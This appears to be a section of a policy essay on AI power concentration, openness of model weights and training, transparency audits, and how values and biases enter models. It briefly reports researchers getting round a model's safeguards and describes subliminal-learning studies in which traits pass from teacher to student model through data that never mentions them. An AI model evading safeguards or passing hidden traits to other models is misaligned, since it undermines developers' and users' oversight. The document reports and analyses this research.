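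*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plan a coup, and compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, because its income does not depend on their work. If AI does most valuable work, companies and governments could need people as little as some oil states need their citizens. People would then lose much of the bargaining power that helps protect their rights.

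Both arguments depend on AI replacing human labour on a very large scale. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay published by the lab Thinking Machines in July 2026, draws on Drago and Laine but makes an argument that also applies to present-day models. A handful of companies decide what values their models express, and millions of people rely on those models for work and advice. The essay argues that a single place where values are set, "however well run, becomes a locus of power to be captured", because whoever controls it can influence all of those people at once. An owner, a government or a faction inside the company could therefore have reason to capture it. The good intentions of the people now in charge offer little protection, because someone else may take their place.

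The essay adds that each lab uses its previous flagship model to generate training data for the next model and to grade that model's answers. If so, anyone who captured the process once could also influence later models, unless someone noticed and corrected it.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as it did in its founding statement. It proposes that users own models and train their own values into them, but competition between several labs, published rules of behaviour and outside audits would also help to some degree to make the position less worth capturing. Still, there is some evidence that owners do use the position. *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025), an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, cites reports that Elon Musk appeared to have suppressed disfavoured information in a language model, and notes that DeepSeek's models censored topics the Chinese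 government wants to suppress.

### Losing access

A customer can use a closed model only while the developer and the developer's government allow it. If a hospital or ministry builds its work around the model, someone in another country can interrupt that work for reasons unrelated to the hospital or ministry.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models within hours. Its older models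 stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack. The public had little basis for deciding between these accounts. Even Amazon was not independent of Anthropic, since it had invested in the company and supplied its computing power.

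*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The legal basis was plausible but uncertain, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers and American export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software over the internet. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day.

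A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called the order a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

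The practical damage was probably small, since few customers could have come to depend on Fable in three days and most could go back to an older model. A similar order against a model that institutions had used for years would do much more harm. The episode also gives some support to Thinking Machines' argument about capture. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic described only a narrower change to the model's behaviour, a filter that blocked the reported technique and also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. Still, by putting pressure on one company, the government changed what users around the world could do with the model.

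### Expertise, ownership and chips

Outsiders are now unable to judge AI developers' claims largely because expertise is concentrated in the leading labs. If those labs taught everything they know about training to anyone who asked, but kept their chips and models, outsiders would become much better at judging these claims. They would still need permission to examine a particular closed model, because the companies own the models.

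Shared errors would probably continue, because they come from many institutions using the same few models and from developers training on similar data with similar methods. If everyone adopted the best lab's recipe, models might become even more alike.

The danger of a power grab comes partly from concentrated expertise and partly from concentrated computing power. Wider expertise would help people find hidden loyalties in AI models and build rival systems, but a group with exclusive use of a million chips could still run far more AI workers than its opponents. Control over a popular model's values comes mainly from ownership, because the company that owns the model decides how to train it, even if thousands of outsiders know how to train it differently.

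Of these dangers, cut-offs have the least to do with expertise. A hospital staffed by machine-learning specialists would have lost access to Fable like everyone else. Downloaded weights would have kept working, but only for users with chips to run them on, and most of those chips are in the United States and China. Scarce expertise matters here mostly because it leaves other countries with fewer good substitutes.

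### The case for few developers

The ability to withdraw Fable within hours alarmed its users, but a regulator would want that ability if a model proved dangerous. No government could withdraw a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Supporters of concentration can also argue that it makes regulation easier in general. An agency can inspect five companies more thoroughly than five hundred. If a model causes harm, a court can identify the company responsible, and the company can probably afford to pay damages. Responsibility is less clear when one firm trains a model, a second alters it and a third runs it for customers. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power, a commitment few small developers could match.

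A regulator that deals with only a few rich companies may also come to depend on them for information, and the companies can lobby for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Chatham House, the London policy institute, warns in an essay on open-source AI that licensing developers could leave the field to the largest ones.

A small number of developers might also find it easier to slow down together, because each can see what the others are doing and an agreement needs only a few signatures. Some lab employees want this option. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. But Chinese developers would have to join the agreement, and a company with few rivals may still be unwilling to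 wait for them. Slowing down may also depend more on concentrated chips than on concentrated expertise, because a government that can monitor the largest computing clusters can limit big training runs even if everyone knows how to carry them out.

The third argument is that secrecy keeps dangerous methods from spreading, since nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence could take years. He therefore argues for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but does not say that only a few companies should build them.

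Konwinski accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find and correct mistakes, so more researchers should be working at the frontier. Who is right may depend on the field. If outsiders find a flaw in a program, its maker can often fix it within days, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast. Secrecy may not last long anyway, since researchers often change employers and, as Stanley notes, California law restricts contracts that would stop them from joining competitors.

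### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI has argued both for and against concentrated expertise at different times. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, set it up as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they feared Google would control advanced AI. They said AI should be as widely distributed as possible and encouraged their researchers to publish.

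In January 2016, Sutskever was already telling his co-founders privately that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. If safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought openness was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, after Musk sued the company for abandoning its original mission.

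In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he thought it would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but could make AI harder to control. A developer with a six-month lead can spend some of that time on safety. If openness lets its rivals catch up, any delay may make it lose the race, possibly to whichever developer took the least care.

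To Bostrom, openness about safety techniques and goals seemed good on both counts, but openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could tighten the race. So a lab that keeps its training methods secret to preserve its lead has no similar reason to hide its safety research or the values it trains into its models.

The founders also worried about control within OpenAI. Sutskever was willing to keep the science secret, but he did not trust any one person to control artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most things people can). In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating a new for-profit structure, he wrote to Musk that the structure would give Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", he wrote, so it made no sense to create a structure that would allow Musk to become the dictator. The email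 became public through the same lawsuit.

OpenAI then became more closed in stages. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse, but released it nine months later. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Chatham House quotes a company statement from the month before: "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness".

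OpenAI has since partly returned to releasing open models. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. In August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it kept its most capable models closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter followed the release of China's Kimi K3.

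Commercial pressure therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI's position at least as much as new evidence about risk did, and a developer's claim that safety requires secrecy is weak evidence that it does. Sutskever's original argument still deserves an answer, because a company with a commercial reason to keep a method secret can still be right that publishing it would be dangerous.

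## Does releasing a model show outsiders how it was made?

Sutskever thought OpenAI could share the benefits of AI without sharing the science. A developer can also publish a model and keep most of the science secret, because the weights are the result of training and contain very little information about how it was done.

### What the weights contain

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights, a configuration file and usually the code that runs the model. These files show the exact architecture, including the number of layers and how they connect. The user can test the model on any input without the developer changing the version during testing. White-box access also lets them alter part of the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and see how this affects the output.

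Working backwards from the weights to the training is much harder. The finished weights are the starting weights plus every adjustment made along the way:

θ(final) = θ(start) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ(T)

Here θ is the full set of weights and each Δ is the adjustment after one batch of text. The download contains only the total. Many different sequences of adjustments could lead to models that behave in much the same way, so nobody can tell from the download which documents the developer chose or in what order it used them. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites experiments that recovered individual training examples from a model's outputs, but a few recovered documents do not show how the developer selected the trillions of other tokens.

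The weights also don't include the rules the developer used to grade answers in post-training, which are in separate code, or the failed experiments, which mostly involved other models. Those experiments can cost as much as the final run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments.

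How much of this a developer adds to the download varies a lot, as three releases show.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is close to the minimum. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who compares model designs, found details in its configuration file and code that were easy to miss in the launch announcement. Of Inkling's 66 layers, 55 can use only the most recent 512 tokens. The other 11 can use the whole text, but they have explicit relative-position information only for the most recent 1,024 tokens.

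Each layer also contains four small convolutions, operations that mix information between neighbouring tokens. An engineer can copy them but can't tell whether they help, because the lab did not publish a comparison of the model with and without them.

The lab did publish an outline of the training, including the algorithms that adjusted the weights and the amount of data used, about 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Post-training began with examples written by other open models. Most of the computing power for post-training then went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and learned from its scores. The outline does not include the tasks or the full scoring rules.

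Thinking Machines Lab discloses even less about its training data. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a disclosure form for the European Union, names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The form asks for the most relevant websites the lab crawled, but the lab lists only broad types of content, such as academic and code-related material. It describes the models that generated its synthetic data as "Internal models and third party models", although it had named Kimi K2.5 elsewhere. A second document, *Training Data Documentation*, covers the company's general practices and is "not specific to any single model". Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest in it".

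The lab's business model may help explain the gap. The lab plans to earn money from Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). That gives it a reason to help customers adapt Inkling, but not to help anyone rebuild it.

With enough chips, an outside team could build a network with Inkling's architecture, train it on its own data and follow the same general order of post-training. The result would be a different model, because the team would have to make its own choices about data, filtering and rewards.

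### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. OpenAI had shown a few months earlier that models solve harder problems if they learn to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, but it had not explained how to train one. DeepSeek's method turned out to be fairly simple. Its researchers took a pretrained model with 671 billion weights and applied a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which they had described in an earlier paper:

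1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests.
2. Have the model write a group of answers, for example 16, each with its reasoning before the final answer.
3. Score each answer automatically, mainly on whether the final result is correct.
4. Compare each score with the average for the group.
5. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average answers become slightly more likely and those in worse answers slightly less likely, with a limit on how far each step can move the model.

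The comparison in step 4 gives each answer an "advantage":

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. An older method trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would score. Using the group's average instead avoids most of that extra computation.

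R1-Zero, the first version of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without being shown how. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. To make R1 itself, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning. They then trained it on about 800,000 more examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. They also reported that they had tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through possible solutions the way a chess program searches through moves, but neither had worked.

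DeepSeek did not publish the problems, the 800,000 examples, the training code or the data behind the pretrained model, so other researchers had to fill in these parts.

Some succeeded within days on a very small scale. A group at Berkeley built TinyZero, which used similar reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion weights on a number puzzle for less than $30. The model learned to check its attempts and try again. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, started Open-R1 to rebuild the missing data and code. It published about 350,000 worked solutions and a 7-billion-weight model that roughly matched one of the small models DeepSeek had released alongside R1. But R1 had generated those solutions, so this was more distillation than independent reconstruction.

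The most informative replication was *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B with a basic version of GRPO, and it scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same starting model. The 17-point gap is a rough measure of how much the published description left out. Several changes, such as skipping problems on which every attempt got the same score and penalising overlong answers more gently, raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The researchers released their code and data.

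DAPO shows that skilled people can quickly recover missing know-how and write it down. But ByteDance is one of the largest technology companies in China, and its researchers were already experts in AI, even though they didn't work at DeepSeek.

Many of the replications also began with Qwen models, which makes their results harder to interpret because Alibaba has not published the models' training data. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a group led from the University of Washington trained a Qwen mathematics model with random scores, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its result on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the scores were based on correctness. Random scores did little for Llama and OLMo models. Some of the apparent success of reinforcement learning may therefore have come from skills that Qwen had already acquired in pretraining,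 but without the training data, outsiders could not check how it had acquired them.

An outside team can now rebuild R1's reasoning stage on another pretrained model, but not R1 itself. The reasoning stage was also the cheaper part. DeepSeek later put its cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the pretrained model.

### OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It published the training data for each stage, the code that filtered the data and trained the models, and intermediate checkpoints. One version went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so that researchers could study questions like the one about Qwen with access to the pretraining data.

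*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully transparent models, lists the checks they allow. Users can confirm that the weights and data are the files the developer says they are, search the data for questions from the model's evaluation tests, and retrain part of the model to see whether they get approximately the same result. The match is only approximate because chips working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently each time, and the differences build up.

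With enough computing power, an outside team could repeat nearly the whole process. The institute estimated that training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. On four chips, the median number in the papers that Hao and colleagues surveyed, the same computation would take about 39 years. A small group could still learn something about how OLMo was made by changing one source of data and training a much smaller model, or by continuing from a published checkpoint.

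Even OLMo 3 met only 17 of 24 requirements for documenting pretraining when Islam and Zaman checked 41 open releases. It got no credit for its account of the computing power used in the final run, its computing provider or the other models it depended on. The institute's published estimate evidently lacked some of the detail the audit required.

Openness on this scale can also make a model worse, because a developer trying to avoid disputes over copyright or privacy may leave out good data that it can't share. *Can Open Be Too Open?* notes that some developers publish most of their data but not all of it for this reason. Still, OLMo 3 is not the only model released this openly. Mozilla describes one from a Swiss public consortium, trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

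### Do open developers disclose more?

The broadest comparison of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what effects it has.

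Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers used an AI agent to help compile public information on the other six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so the results partly reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise.

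IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell from the previous edition, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers made many requirements stricter and kept only nine indicators unchanged.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies with open-weight models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models about 35. The open group also led in all three areas. But its whole lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have had far more influence, averaged 30. The table gives each open developer's total and the percentage of indicators it met on four topics.

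| Company | Total score | Model information | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 75% | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 75% | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 31 | 75% | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 75% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| Average of all 13 | 40.7 | 38% | 31% | 15% | 26% |

All five open developers scored well on model information, such as size and architecture, though a download largely reveals this anyway. Six of the eight closed developers scored zero there. On data, the three influential open developers scored close to the average for the whole group. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. IBM was also the only developer to release the code for training its model.

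*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found a similar pattern across 39 models. On average, developers documented 97% of the architecture information the benchmark covers, but 48.4% of the information on training and data. The paper adds that a fine-tuned model may keep the original's abilities but not its documentation, so someone who downloads an adapted version may know even less about where it came from.

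The Transparency Index excludes non-profits, so it has no score for OLMo. Islam and Zaman's audit covers both companies and non-profits, using 24 of the index's indicators. The 27 open-weight releases in the audit met an average of 5.2 indicators, and the 14 fully open releases met an average of 16.1. Every fully open release met at least 14, while no open-weight release met more than 10. Some of this difference follows from the definition, since a model counts as fully open partly because its developer shared data and code. Developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but they adequately explained how they had acquired it for only five and gave the mix of subjects for none.

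Developers don't necessarily disclose more as they gain experience. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure scores fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Meta named its data sources and their proportions for the first Llama model in 2023 but gave no equivalent breakdown for later ones. The audit depends on judgement about whether a document meets a requirement. An AI model scored the documents first, and both researchers then checked every score. The second could see the first's work, so the audit can't show how often they would have agreed independently.

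### What scientists do with released models

A researcher can learn a lot from a model without being able to rebuild it. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined how scientists use foundation models, based on 1,629 models released by 2024 and 522,248 papers that cited them. A language model used the sentences around each citation to classify whether the scientists had only mentioned the cited model, used it unchanged, or customised it, usually by fine-tuning. The researchers corrected for the classifier's mistakes, which would otherwise have more than doubled the estimate of customisation.

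Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Customisation accounted for 40% of open-model adoptions and 18% of closed-model ones. This is good evidence that scientists use the freedom to change open models. It doesn't show that openness caused the whole difference, because scientists who already plan to fine-tune a model have a reason to choose an open one.

The 78% figure is limited evidence about today's large language models. Vision models made up 62% of use. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of newly built models had a billion or more. In most fields, researchers used models that were three to six years old.

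From 2020 to 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open models, though closed models started from a much lower base. The study covers mainly English-language papers and misses any use they didn't cite.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to list every model used in each of 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026. A manual check of 425 entries found 94.6% correct. Nearly half of the papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of the papers that used these companies' models used one from OpenAI.

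By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers using those companies' models relied on at least one deprecated version, meaning one whose retirement the provider had announced. For 34.3%, the provider had shut down at least one version, so nobody could fully repeat the experiments through an official service. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from the three companies was no longer available. Only 14% of references to closed models gave the exact version, so Dong and colleagues often had to work out the dates from a general name such as "GPT-4".

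Open weights largely solve the problem of checking old scientific results. Anyone who has kept a copy can run the same model years later, even without knowing how the developer trained it.

However, use of the largest open models is still concentrated in relatively few institutions. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if all institutions have equal shares of use and approaches 1 if a single institution has all of it. In 2026 the figure was 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion parameters and about 0.82 for those with up to 10 billion. It was around 0.81 even for older language models, which run on modest hardware, so much of the inequality exists because some institutions publish far more than others. The extra concentration for large models probably reflects the cost of running them.

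Similarly, in each year from 2023, countries whose researchers used open-weight models more tended to be richer. The link to wealth was weaker for closed models, perhaps because researchers can pay for a few thousand requests without buying any chips. A poorly funded group may find a closed model easier to use than a large open one, even though it reveals less and may be withdrawn.

### Whether people can learn the tacit part

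Sceptics doubt that documentation, even if complete, would teach outsiders to train models. Good evidence from other fields supports this doubt. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded using published papers alone, and that every team that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

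AI researchers have an advantage over those laser builders because they can share the code itself, not just a description of it. They can also publish much of what went wrong. In a retrospective on training the open model Marin 32B, its team reported that the loss kept jumping and several attempted fixes failed. The team eventually changed part of the architecture midway and continued from the existing weights. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how engineers restarted a run after a trillion tokens because the new model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. They traced the problem to a bug in how the software set the starting weights on different chips. Readers can learn from this to compare a new model with an old one early in training, which they might otherwise learn only through an expensive failure.

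Some of this knowledge is published in a form that others can use directly. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a remedy for a type of instability that can ruin large training runs. When certain internal scores grow too large, the training code scales back the weights that produce them. The team reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the loss. Engineers who adopt the method don't need the experience to predict when that instability will appear.

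Courses let people practise as well as read. In Stanford's *Language Modeling from Scratch*, whose materials are public, students write their own tokeniser and model, speed up the code, filter web data, fit scaling curves and apply reinforcement learning. Someone who finishes it will have made many of the common mistakes at a scale where they cost little.

Practice at large scale is much harder to get. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab, which built Inkling in less than nine months, had gained it at leading labs. Large clusters also have problems that small ones rarely do. Meta reported that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, or about once every three hours. Outsiders can learn from Meta's paper to expect such faults, but they would need a cluster of similar size to practise dealing with them.

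## Does openness help outsiders find a model's built-in assumptions and biases?

People learn to train large models by running large clusters, but anyone with a chatbot account can start looking for a model's built-in assumptions. For example, they can ask about Taiwan in English and in Chinese and compare the answers. Openness helps with this work only if the weights or training data reveal assumptions that such questions would miss. Whether they do depends on how the assumptions got into the model and how plainly they show in its answers.

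### How assumptions get in

The filters that developers apply before pretraining can remove most of the available text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested some common filters on a large pool of text. A filter for English kept 28.2% of it, and a rule that a document must contain at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of", kept 50.4%. Engineers use these filters to remove junk, but the filters also determine whose writing the model mostly learns from.

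Developers often filter documents for "quality" by collecting examples of good text and training a small program, called a classifier, to pick out documents that resemble them. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rephrased documents in the style of Wikipedia, and a filter for educational text then classified about 7% of them differently. The filter's results evidently depended on tone as well as substance.

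Training text can also carry views that the developer never considered. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched it closely. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases. This can happen without anyone planning it, because state-approved articles are widespread on the Chinese web and programs that collect web pages collect them too.

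Post-training can build in the views of the raters who grade a model's answers and of the people who write their instructions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a lab might want its raters to do any of three jobs: apply the lab's own views to new cases, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or make decisions on the public's behalf. A lab that wants its own views applied can ask which answer best fits company policy and overrule raters who get it wrong. A lab that wants to learn public opinion needs a representative sample and should record disagreement, since a majority vote turns a 60–40 split into a single rule. Coyne finds that labs often explain these choices only partly or not at all, so readers can't tell whose judgement the model learned. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters' working conditions may also distort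 their ratings and proposes a way to test this, but doesn't show that it happens.

People can't grade millions of answers, so many labs train a reward model on human raters' choices and let it do most of the grading. The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same ratings, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

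Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama favoured words about achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any raters were involved. It also appeared and persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the study doesn't show that the two families would give users different career advice. But a lab that recruits its raters carefully can still end up with values that came from the pretrained model. Only someone with the weights could have run this experiment, because a chatbot's users never interact with its reward model.

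Labs also write some values down in specifications and system prompts. A specification describes how a model should behave, and a lab can use it to produce example answers or to guide the model that grades answers. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the service's operator puts before every conversation. It isn't part of the weights, so the operator can change it overnight without retraining the model. Someone who studies a downloaded open model may therefore see different behavior than they would in the developer's own app.

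Publishing the weights doesn't change who made these decisions. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to build values into a model "value-encoding power" and points out that the creators of open models keep it.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

When a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), some of the teacher's assumptions pass to the student through the content. If the teacher avoids a subject, the examples it writes will avoid it too. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and co-authors found that a preference can also pass through data that never mentions it. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The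 student then became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

This worked only when the teacher and student shared a base model. The numbers apparently contained a pattern specific to that model's weights, rather than a message that a person or a different model could read.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The trait passed most strongly with medium-sized add-ons, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training.

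Nief and colleagues ran these tests on open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. Cloud and co-authors had also seen the effect in OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applied to those models.

An auditor who reads a distilled dataset could therefore miss a trait that the data passes on. The risk seems greatest when a lab uses one version of a model to train another version built on the same base. It seems small for a model like Inkling, which learned from examples written by Kimi K2.5 but had its own pretraining. Any assumptions Inkling inherited would more likely be visible in those examples, if Thinking Machines Lab published them.

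Open models make it more common for products to inherit flaws from a base model, because so many developers build on the same few. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists biases among the flaws that can spread from a base model to all the products made from it. The provider of a closed model can correct a flaw for every customer at once, but people who have downloaded an open model must choose to install the correction.

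### What people have found by asking questions

Early researchers tested language models with opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and co-authors put questions from American public-opinion surveys to several models and compared the answers with those of different groups of Americans. This method gives clear numbers that can be compared with human answers. But in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues object that models' answers to direct questions change with the wording and the order of the options, and that people rarely use chatbots this way.

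Their own method was less direct. They took 3,991 political figures from recent history and asked 19 models to describe each one, with no hint that the description was a test. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They did this in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They also labelled the figures with 61 tags for the causes each figure supported or opposed.

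Both the language and the model's origin affected how favourably models described people. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models' answers were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while the Chinese models' answers were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

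The title slightly overstates what the method can show. A model may resemble its creators because they shaped it deliberately, or because both learned from the same newspapers. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so a model biased in favor of a general could have graded glowing praise of him as neutral.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured a more easily defined behavior, refusal to answer. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, including DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned events or people that the Chinese government is known to have censored. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates were 60% for BaiChuan, about 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. No American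 model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

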